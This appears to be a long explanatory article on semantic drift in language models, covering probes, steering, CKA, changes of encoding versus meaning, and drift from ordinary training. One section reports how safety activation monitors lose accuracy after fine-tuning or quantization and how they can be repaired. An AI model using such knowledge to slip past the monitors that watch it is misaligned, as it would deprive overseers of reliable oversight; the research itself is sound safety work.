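# Semantic drift induction: whether a language model's representation of a concept can be made to shift slowly

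## How a language model represents a concept and how researchers read it

Semantic drift induction means making many small changes to a language model, or to its input text, so that its internal representation of a concept moves away from where it began. Drift here means change that accumulates over many steps and does not return to its starting point by itself. The term is not established. The closest one comes from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) defines semantic drift as the gap between a class's true average representation after later training and the older estimate of it, and treats this drift as a problem to correct. Most of what researchers know about causing drift on purpose comes from experiments with other aims, so a fair amount of the evidence is only indirect.

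Suppose a researcher examines a model's internal activity and finds that it classes the statement "Napoleon was unusually short for his time" as false. After a thousand changes to the model, each too slight to notice, the same method indicates that it classes the statement as true. The model's belief about Napoleon may have changed. Its concept of truth may have changed, so that it now treats popular stories in general as true. Or it may sort statements exactly as before but represent the distinction in a different part of its internal activity, which makes the researcher's reading wrong.

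The case is invented, but researchers have studied similar real ones. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found statements whose representation changed from non-factual to factual within a few turns of conversation. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tracked a small Qwen model over up to 11,800 steps of training on text with planted falsehoods.

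### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it (and from the tokens before it), and adds the result back. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes this as

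h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call its value at one token and one layer an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and from those scores into probabilities for the next token.

A model's activations depend on its weights and its context. The weights are the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes, and the context is the text the model is processing. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. They then adjust the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources that fine-tuning needs by keeping the original weights fixed and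 training a correction made of two thin matrices. For a 2,304-by-2,304 weight matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains about 37,000 numbers instead of 5.3 million. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training, which lets researchers compare the model before and after further training.

### Concepts as directions

Most work on reading these activations assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction. The idea is older than today's models. In early word vectors, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same direction represented gender in both pairs. The assumption is now called the linear representation hypothesis, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts 447 papers that used the term in 2025 alone. The strong form of the hypothesis is that models represent all their features as directions,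 and the weak form is that they represent some of them that way.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong form almost certainly false for this kind of model, though it grants that directions approximate some human concepts well. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples: numbers that lie on a spiral and, in an older type of network, token positions that lie in concentric shells. The problem with the weak form is that hardly anything could refute it, because it covers only some concepts and any counterexample can be counted among the rest.

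Accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers define the concept. In a model trained on games of Othello, a linear probe for black and white pieces was 62–75% accurate. When researchers changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy rose to 99%. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim about how a model represents a concept to specify the model, the layer, the concept and the data. This is especially important in drift experiments, because researchers change the model or its context and hope that the old direction still applies.

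Calendar concepts are the best-known exception to the idea that a model represents each concept as a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires two dimensions, and use the circle for calendar arithmetic. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) later moved activations along a curve fitted through such points, and the answers changed smoothly and in order.

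Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute the continuous interpretation. When they pushed an activation around the weekday circle at an early layer, the downstream effect was slight near each day and abrupt between days. The change was smoother only when they pushed close to the output. They also found little evidence that activations normally fall between days. Adding a clock time to the sentence shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and a phrase like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. A steady push along a path that looks smooth therefore need not pass through intermediate meanings.

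### Finding a direction, with numbers

The simpler of two common methods is the difference of means. Researchers collect activations for texts that have the concept and for texts that lack it, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.

d = (average of h over true statements) − (average of h over false statements)

The other is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the concept from activations. A logistic probe learns a weight vector w and an offset b, and converts an activation into a probability:

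p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" after a factual question, and held back a tenth of the questions to test it.

A smaller example uses vectors of two numbers instead of 2,304, with two true statements and two false ones. The activations for the true statements average (4, 2) and those for the false ones average (2, 1), so the difference d is (2, 1). To classify a statement with d, researchers take the dot product of d and the statement's activation and check whether the score is above or below 7.5, which is halfway between the scores of the two averages. The probe in this example has weights w = (0, 4) and bias b = −6. A logistic regression with a very light penalty on large weights approaches the direction of w.

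| Statement | Activation | Score along d | Probe score | p(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True A | (6, 2) | 14 | 2 | 0.88 |
| True B | (2, 2) | 6 | 2 | 0.88 |
| False A | (4, 1) | 9 | −2 | 0.12 |
| False B | (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |

The difference of means gets two of the four wrong. The probe gets all four right because it gives no weight to the first number, which varies a lot among statements of the same kind.

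If each of the thousand small changes adds (0.002, 0.001) to False A, together they move it from (4, 1) to (6, 2), the position of a true statement. The probe's score rises evenly from −2 to 2 and crosses zero at step 500. Whether a real model's representation would move this evenly is still an open question, and the weekday result is a reason for doubt.

### Other instruments

Steering uses a direction to change a model's behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation v with v + m·d, where d is the direction and m sets the strength (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*). In the toy example, adding d once turns each false activation into one of the true activations.

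A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of learned directions. Researchers hope that each entry will match something a person can name, but the method is less reliable than its popularity suggests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four designs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and three recovered only 7–9% of those features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report that these dictionaries also tend to break concepts with curved representations into fragments.

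Activation patching tests how an activation affects a model's output by copying it from one run into another. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves one activation, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that activation carried information the model uses to name the city.

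Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how alike two sets of activations are, from 0 to 1, when two networks (or two checkpoints) process the same inputs. With X and Y as the two tables of activations, one row per input and each column centred on zero, *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives the linear version as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score does not change if one set is rotated or uniformly rescaled, and small samples can inflate it, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns.

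CKA's insensitivity to rotation matters for drift. Suppose further training swapped the two numbers in every toy activation and the later layers adapted to match. The model would sort statements as before, and CKA would stay at 1. But a frozen probe, trained earlier and reused without retraining, would receive (1, 4) for False A, score it at 10 and classify it as true. Researchers need a separate test to distinguish that false alarm from a real change of meaning.

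### Reading a concept and changing it

A direction that predicts a concept need not be one the model uses. The toy probe gives no weight to the first number because it is noisy, but true and false statements differ in that number on average, and later layers may well respond to it. A push along the probe's direction does not change that number. If drift changed only the first number, the probe would not detect it.

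Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap in three models of roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a continuous family of directions between the two recipes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

Here Σ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class, I is the identity matrix, and the larger λ is, the more that variation is ignored. In the toy example, λ close to zero gives (0, 1), the probe's direction, and a very large λ gives d. They compared all directions with the side effect on neutral text held equal, so that none could appear better just by disturbing the model more.

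The best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering, for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. The best probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. The best steering direction was much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, steering along a direction at or near the best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21–64% as much as steering along the difference of means.

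The gap's existence is better established than its size. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means in the main experiment, but typically much worse when the probe and the steering prompt used the same text. Sadeghi and Becker also measured shifts in preference, which don't necessarily change the model's answer. Still, the ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, which is hard to attribute to chance.

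A finer-grained experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features. They compared the features the probe weighted most with those that the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive to. The two lists shared only about 12% of their entries, though that is well above chance. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing features that were only on the probe's list flipped 6%.

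In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) trace the small effect of readable directions partly to the layers downstream. In the four models they tested, the output was sensitive to movement along only about 23 to 47 effective dimensions, around 1% of the residual stream, and these dimensions varied with the context. On their measure, difference-of-means directions moved the output 26.4% more than probe directions did. To promote a concept, a push also has to be aligned correctly for the context, and the context has to leave room for the concept to increase. A badly aligned push can suppress the concept instead.

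Measuring slow drift therefore takes more than a probe or a behavioural test alone, and the stronger experiments use both. A probe can show a concept's representation shifting while the model's behaviour stays the same, and behaviour can shift along a direction that the probe barely detects.

### Where a push can go in

Researchers can push a model's representation of a concept through the context, the weights or the activations. Pushing through the context means adding text, such as another turn of conversation or another example. Pushing through the weights means training either the whole model or a LoRA correction. Pushing through the activations is called steering and, like adding text, leaves the weights unchanged.

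Steering, conversation and training differ in how long their effects last. Steering stops when the researcher stops adding the vector, though any text the model wrote under its influence stays in the context. A conversation's effect can build for as long as the conversation runs, but a new conversation starts without it. Only changed weights carry over into every later conversation, so the effect of steering or conversation becomes permanent only if someone trains the model on the text it wrote.

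## A change of meaning versus a change of encoding

A concept's encoding changes when the model represents it with different neurons or directions but still uses it to draw the same distinctions. This happens to neurons during ordinary pretraining. A change of meaning alters the distinctions, so the model groups, ranks or uses some cases differently. Both kinds of change alter the model's activations, and a long series of small updates could produce both.

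An exact definition needs a fixed set of texts. Let h₀(x) be the activation for text x before the change and h₁(x) the activation for the same text afterwards. In a pure change of encoding, one map connects the old activations with the new ones,

h₁(x) = A·h₀(x) + b

with the same invertible matrix A and the same offset b for every text, and the later layers have adjusted so that they treat every text as before. The meaning has changed if the model now puts at least one text in a different group, ranks it differently against the others, or uses it differently in producing its output.

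Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a reason for choosing this kind of map, called an affine map. Suppose two models assign identical scores to every next token on every text. Each model's scores are its output matrix Λ times its final activation, so Λ₁h₁(x) = Λ₀h₀(x). If the columns of Λ₁ are linearly independent, then h₁(x) is a fixed matrix times h₀(x). That matrix is invertible as long as the activations span the whole space. An output layer with biases also allows the offset b. The proof covers only the last layer. In earlier layers, two models with the same outputs may differ in more complicated ways, and there the affine map is a working assumption.

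Every probe for the old activations has an exact counterpart for the new ones, which inverts the map and then applies the old probe. A frozen probe goes wrong because it reads the new activations without first inverting the map.

### Rotating every item, then moving one

Suppose a model represents each food with two numbers. The first is positive for fruits and negative for vegetables, with tomatoes counted as vegetables, as in cooking. Further training then rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a), and the later layers adjust to match.

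| Food | Before | After rotation | Frozen probe, after | Retrained probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | vegetable | fruit |
| Pear | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | fruit | fruit |
| Carrot | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | vegetable | vegetable |
| Tomato | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | fruit | vegetable |

The frozen probe still uses the first number and gets two of four right, which is chance. A retrained probe uses the second number and gets all four right. CKA stays at 1, as it does under any rotation, and only the frozen probe wrongly indicates a change of meaning.

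Smaller rotations do less damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) derives the rule for two classes that form equally round clouds. After a rotation by an angle θ, a frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them, which is 87% at 30 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. Probes are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Under this rule, a 30-degree rotation would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87.

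For a change of meaning, we can undo the rotation and move only tomato, from (−2, −1) to (2, 0), halfway between apple and pear. The frozen probe then changes its answer only for tomato. Retraining it on the old labels doesn't fix this, because any straight line that has apple and pear on one side has tomato there too. Remapping doesn't fix it either, because the only affine map that leaves apple, pear and carrot in place leaves every point in place.

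A change in one concept's meaning is easy to miss. If tomato had stopped at (1, −1), a probe retrained on all four old labels could have moved its boundary to 1.5 and classified tomato as a vegetable again. A probe trained only on the other three foods would have classified it as a fruit, so researchers should leave the items they suspect out of the retraining. Overall similarity scores can also miss the change when there are many items. With four foods, tomato's move lowers CKA from 1 to 0.43, but with 1,000 foods, 250 at each starting position, moving one of them lowers it only to 0.996. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that activation vectors in real models stayed highly aligned after substantial fine-tuning, even though individual sparse-autoencoder features flipped.

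The change in the model's representation of "tomato" could reflect a new belief about tomatoes or a new concept of fruit, and the definition above covers both. If its representations of "cucumber" and "pumpkin" moved as well, the model has probably switched to the botanical sense of "fruit" rather than just changed its belief about tomatoes.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) produced a real version of the tomato case in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned language models on invented places and the countries they belong to. After learning that "Bergadena", a name built from Bergamo and Pasadena, is in Greece, the model gave wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. Random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" had almost no such effect. After training on a million new facts, accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by 39 percentage points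 when the new names resembled real ones and by no more than 4 when they were random identifiers.

Their explanation is that the model stores a fact as a link between the subject's activation and an answer. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" would then push every other place toward Greece in proportion to how much its activation overlaps with Bergadena's. To test this, they made four sets of 10,000 names that resembled real cities to different degrees. Accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, from the least to the most similar set.

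Kaplan and colleagues also measured how far the activations for known places moved, as one minus the cosine between old and new activations. With identifiers, this distance rose to about 0.05 while the model learned the question format, then stopped rising. With name-like places, it kept rising to about 0.11, and the model forgot facts. So movement of about 0.05 was nearly harmless, and you could not have told from the distance alone where the harm began. Kaplan and colleagues also point out that training may have damaged the model's recall of Milan's country without erasing the knowledge.

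### Other things called drift

Neuroscientists use "representational drift" for something close to a change of encoding. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, define it as change in the neural representation of a task without any change in performance on that task. The change has to accumulate rather than revert, which distinguishes it from passing fluctuations in attention or excitability. They call a change that improves performance learning, and one that worsens it forgetting. In the standard example, an animal repeatedly explores the same environment. Over days or weeks, individual neurons in its hippocampus come to respond to different things, but the information researchers can read from the whole population stays comparatively stable. Semantic drift also has to accumulate, but it can change performance, since a change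 of meaning may well alter what a model does.

Even in brains, drift doesn't look like a pure rotation. *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) measured how similar the responses in each session were to one another, and found that these similarities had a correlation of only about 0.4 between sessions. This correlation hardly depended on how far apart the sessions were. The relations between responses seem to change, but within limits, and measurement noise could be part of the reason the correlation is below 1.

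"Concept drift" in data streams is nearly the reverse of semantic drift induction, in which the model changes and the test texts stay fixed. An example of concept drift is an unchanged spam filter whose rule no longer fits the messages it receives because spammers have changed their wording.

Linguists study how word meanings change in a community of speakers, as when "awful" went from meaning "inspiring awe" to meaning "very bad". A model trained on newer text may pick up such a change, but the change happened among people. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into Deferred Semantic Drift in LLMs*, use "drift" for the way a model settles on a meaning for an ambiguous word once later words have made it clear. This kind of drift happens within a single text and doesn't accumulate from one update to the next.

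The mistake most likely to matter in practice is taking a mere change in behaviour for a change of meaning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned the models on text from which three of the six forms had been deleted. The deleted forms' share of the models' output soon fell from half to near zero. But when a deleted form appeared in the context, the models still treated it as equivalent to its synonyms and correctly predicted what followed. Its activation was almost the same as theirs.

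The deleted forms separated from their synonyms and began to look like different symbols only after orders of magnitude more training. That regrouping is a change of meaning, and Luo and colleagues attribute it to noise that builds up over the updates. They found the same order of events in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representation of French deteriorated only after that. Until then, putting French back into the training data immediately restored the model's French output.

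### Combining four tests

A frozen probe tests whether the old coordinates still encode the distinction. A retrained probe, fitted to the new activations with the old labels, tests whether a linear classifier can still find it. Relations between items, such as pairwise similarities, show whether the same items are still close together, and the model's behaviour shows whether it still treats them the same way.

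The rotated foods, the moved tomato and the deleted grammar forms each give a different pattern of results. Other rows come from working out what would make the tests disagree.

| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Relations between items | Behaviour | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Same | Same | No change, or one too small to detect |
| Fails | Works | Same | Same | Change of encoding |
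| Works | Works | Same | Changed | Change in later layers only |
| Errs on a few items | Errs on the same items | Those items have new neighbours | Changed for those items | Change of meaning |
| Fails | Works | Same | Changed in some tasks | Change of encoding to which only part of the model has adjusted |
| Fails | Works | Changed | Same | Reorganisation that the tested behaviour does not depend on |
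| Fails | Fails | Changed | Same | Information in a form or layer that the probe does not cover |
| Fails | Fails | Changed | Changed | Loss of the distinction, or a large change of meaning |

These are only the most likely explanations. A retrained linear probe can fail even when the information is still present. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a non-linear probe recovered syntactic structure more accurately than linear probes did, in several languages. A frozen probe can also succeed after the encoding has changed, if the change is in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

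The distances between items are the hardest column to interpret, because an affine map can stretch activations as well as rotate them, and stretching changes the distances while preserving every linear distinction. It is therefore safer to first fit a map from the new activations to the old ones and then look for items that are still out of place. This requires far more texts than there are numbers in an activation, because with fewer, the map can fit almost any rearrangement, including the tomato's.

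Behaviour needs its own column because the other tests only show what information is available to the model. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats similarity between two representations as the limiting case in which the task is to reconstruct the input. Two representations that are similar in this sense support any task derived from the input equally well, but a model may not use all the information available to it.

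### When only part of the model adjusts

Suppose the food model has two later components, one that classifies foods as fruits or vegetables and one that picks recipes. Training rotates every activation by 90 degrees as before, and the classifying component adjusts, but the recipe component keeps using the first number. The model still classifies an apple as a fruit and a tomato as a vegetable, but it puts the apple in the soup and the tomato in the fruit salad.

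The frozen probe is at chance, the retrained probe is perfect and CKA is 1, so the internal tests point to a change of encoding. But it isn't purely a change of encoding by the definition above, because the recipe component treats some foods differently. The meaning has changed for choosing recipes but not for answering questions.

This still differs from the tomato case in how one could repair it. Rotating the activations back just before they enter the recipe component would correct every food at once, whereas no single map does that when only the tomato has moved. A researcher who suspects partial adjustment can rotate the inputs back for one component at a time and see whether normal behaviour returns.

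Something like a change of encoding has also turned up outside language models. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the weights. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) looks for cases in which a newly trained probe can still read the classes from the averaged model's last hidden layer while the model's own classifier gets them wrong. It also retrains only the final classifier on 200 balanced examples. If accuracy recovers, at least part of the fault was in the original classifier.

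### Relations or use

Whether the recipe model's concept of fruit has changed depends on what one thinks gives a concept its meaning. One view is that meaning comes from internal relations, that is, from which items are near one another and which are far apart. Rotation preserves these distances, so on this view it doesn't change the concept. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) points out that rotation can still completely reorganise what single neurons respond to. The recipe model would therefore have the same concept as before, but a faulty component.

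But relations can change without affecting what a network does. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and no other operations. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible Q, leaves the output unchanged because Q and its inverse cancel. The distances between hidden activations generally do change, unless Q is a rotation or reflection. With more freedom of this kind, they arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. They also trained a non-linear network on handwritten digits and reshaped its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, while its predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set. If meaning consisted only of relations, this would have changed all the network's concepts without changing how it classified the digits.

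The objection is weaker for networks that nobody has deliberately rearranged. Braun and colleagues proved that when noise disturbs the weights of their linear networks, the solutions with the lowest expected error all share the same table of similarities, which the task determines. Training may favour such solutions, though Braun and colleagues did not study how training reaches them. Relations are therefore decent evidence about meaning in ordinary networks, but weaker evidence in deliberately manipulated ones.

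The rival view is that use determines meaning. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criterion that activations represent a property only if the system uses the information they carry about it to perform a task. On this view, the recipe model's concept has changed for recipes, and the elephants pose no problem because the network uses its activations to the same effect.

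But use can change while the concept seems to stay the same. The bilingual model could still make sense of French after it had stopped writing it. A defender can answer that making sense of French is also a use, which seems right, but then whether the meaning has changed depends on the task. Harding's criterion is explicitly relative to a task, which *Representation in large language models* counts as a significant difference from its own account. A language model performs many tasks, and a concept's meaning could change in only some of them.

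Researchers can run experiments on drift without settling this question. Evidence for a change of meaning is most convincing when the same items change both their neighbours and their effect on the output. If only one of these changes, it is useful to report which one and in which task.

### What happens to safety monitors when the model changes

The largest test of frozen probes comes from AI safety. Companies can use a probe to monitor a deployed model, for example to flag harmful requests, but the model often changes after the probe is trained. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them without retraining them after twelve kinds of model update.

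There were four monitors. One each detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations and personal information, and the fourth, called "refusal-compliance", distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. Duan trained each monitor at six layers, with five probes per layer on different subsamples of the data. That makes 2,880 combinations, or cells, of which 2,520 were complete; the rest needed quantized versions of Gemma that were not publicly available. A drop in AUC counted as large if it was at least 0.05, and a probe counted as unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

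Some updates quantized the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The others fine-tuned it with LoRA adapters, which were either kept separate from the original weights or merged into them. A variant called QLoRA trains the adapter on top of a quantized model.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
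| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantization | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast does not depend on Duan's exact threshold. At any value from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of large drops stayed below 7% for quantization overall and above 35% for every kind of adapter. However, there is less independent evidence than the number of cells suggests, because all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four per model, and merging an adapter made almost no difference to which probes failed.

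Large drops occurred in 57.1% of cells for the monitor for personal information, 35.9% for harmful prompts, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to rewrite text without personal information, which may explain part of the 57.1%. But fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal-compliance monitor comparatively stable, so retraining a behaviour need not break the probe that monitors it.

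Duan could also predict, to a useful degree, which probes would fail. In three of four tests, a predictor that used only information available before the update ranked the drops in performance better than simple averages by update or monitor did. One of those three tests used kinds of update that were not in its training data. The predictor did not clearly beat the averages on a new model.

Most of the lost accuracy was recoverable. In a check of 42 cells, probes retrained on the updated model regained a median of 98% of what the frozen ones had lost. Duan then tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Of the 216 cells chosen for this test, 105 needed no repair, and the map repaired the other 111.

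The threshold for success was lenient: a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70. The actual repairs returned AUC to about its original level, reaching 0.853–0.861 for personal information, compared with 0.855 originally, and 0.954–0.958 for harmful prompts, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched texts made the results worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

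This pattern fits a change of encoding, but it doesn't rule out a change of meaning for a few items, because AUC is an average over many texts and Duan did not compare relations or the model's behaviour item by item. The repair could also hide such a change, a risk that anchored probes are meant to reduce.

Tsatsos studied larger updates and found a more reassuring result. He trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them without retraining to chat versions and to versions trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning versions, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, more than the 82–86% predicted by the cosine rule, probably because part of the rotation was in directions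 that don't affect the probes' scores.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a collection of unsafe prompts and harmless prompts that use the same alarming words. Duan used the same collection for refusal-compliance, the monitor that held up best. Tsatsos also selected a good layer for each probe, while Duan included all six layers whether or not they suited the monitor. How well a frozen probe works after the model is updated seems to depend at least as much on the concept and the layer as on the size of the update.

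Duan's study does not test long sequences of updates, because each of its twelve updates started from the original model. The results therefore can't show whether the effects of fifty small adapters applied in a row would add up, cancel out or defeat the repair. The nearest evidence is from Dingeto (2026). In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto kept training models and found that frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. An affine map fitted without labels restored the probes in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of what the probes had lost, and the rest required stretching activations along about 16 to 64 directions. So after long training, a CKA score below 1 does not by itself show that the meaning has changed.

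## Drift that ordinary training produces on its own

Undirected drift is drift that ordinary training or noise produces unintentionally. Researchers who try to induce drift have to account for it. If they make a thousand small updates to a model and a concept's representation moves, any other thousand small updates might have caused some of that movement.

### Why the weights keep moving

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a language model, the loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. At each step, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) takes a small random batch of text and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction,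 with the learning rate, η, setting the distance.

The weights keep moving after the loss stops falling. Each batch is a different sample, so its gradient is rarely zero even when the average gradient over all batches is. Many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, so the weights can move among them without raising the loss.

For example, suppose a network with two weights computes w₂·w₁·x and is trained to return x. Every pair (w₁, w₂) whose product is 1 does this perfectly, including (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), though the hidden activation w₁·x is twice as large for the second pair. If a random disturbance raises w₁ from 1 to 1.1, the output becomes 10% too large, and gradient descent lowers both weights until their product is 1 again. They end up at about (1.054, 0.949) rather than (1, 1), because training corrects only the part of the disturbance that affected the output. The hidden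 activation is now 5.4% larger than before, and the next disturbance starts from these new weights.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, derived how batch noise does this in a linear network that learns to reproduce its input from one random example at a time. The gradient pulls the weights back when they move in directions that change the average loss, so in those directions they only fluctuate around the best value. Nothing pulls them back along the set of equally good solutions, so there they follow a random walk. A penalty on large weights rules out the stretching in the two-weight example and leaves only rotation. Apart from small fluctuations that average out, the hidden activations for all inputs rotate together and the output weights rotate to match, so only the encoding changes.

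The walk slows sharply as the learning rate η falls. In this network, a batch pushes the weights along the set of solutions only if earlier batches have knocked them slightly off it. The average squared step is therefore proportional to η² times the variance of those deviations. That variance is proportional to η, so the walk's rate is proportional to η³, and halving the learning rate makes the walk eight times slower. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) derives a rate proportional to η² instead for cases where the noise pushes directly along the set of solutions.

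Braun and colleagues simulated random walks among equally good solutions in linear networks. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden activations at the start of a walk quickly lost accuracy, although the network's output never changed. A frozen monitor that reads a language model's activations could also lose accuracy after the model is updated.

### Neurons in a code model

Linear networks are very different from language models. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, looked for similar drift in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming with public checkpoints. He used 35 checkpoints, covering pretraining from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate.

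The concepts in this study are 169 constructs of the Python language, such as the "for" loop and the built-in function "len". The neurons are 147,456 hidden units in the model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. Wilam (2026) describes in *Calibrated concept profiles* how he decided which neurons carry a construct. For the "for" loop, he generated 720 pieces of code with real loops and 720 in which "for" appears in another role, such as inside a comment or a name. He expressed each neuron's activations in units of its ordinary spread, then subtracted its average on the second set from its average on the first. The 7,373 neurons (5%) with the largest differences count as the construct's carriers.

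A list like this changes somewhat when the test code changes, even if the model stays the same. Wilam therefore generated the whole set of test code twice and measured how much the two resulting lists overlapped. At a trained checkpoint, the overlap was about 84%, compared with 5% for two random lists. He treats the remaining 16% as noise and subtracts it from every change between checkpoints. This probably underestimates the noise slightly, because both versions share the same eight basic code structures per construct.

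The model's behaviour settled early. Wilam followed 24 loss curves at positions where the grammar of 16 constructs determines or strongly limits the next token, as with the colon that ends the first line of a loop. From 84 billion tokens onward, 4% of the way through the training he covers, 20 of the curves were flat, four rose and none fell.

Dates taken from a model's outputs can be too late, because a change can be present in the activations before the output layer can use it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, examined an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B on the text "The keys to the cabinet". The final activation favoured "is" when they applied that checkpoint's own output matrix, but "are" when they applied the output matrix from the end of training. The activation therefore already contained information that the checkpoint's own output layer could not use. In small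 models trained from scratch, raising only the output matrix's learning rate closed this kind of gap sooner. In Pythia, the output matrix reorganised in roughly the first 1% of training, so this delay is unlikely to explain what Wilam found over the following trillions of tokens.

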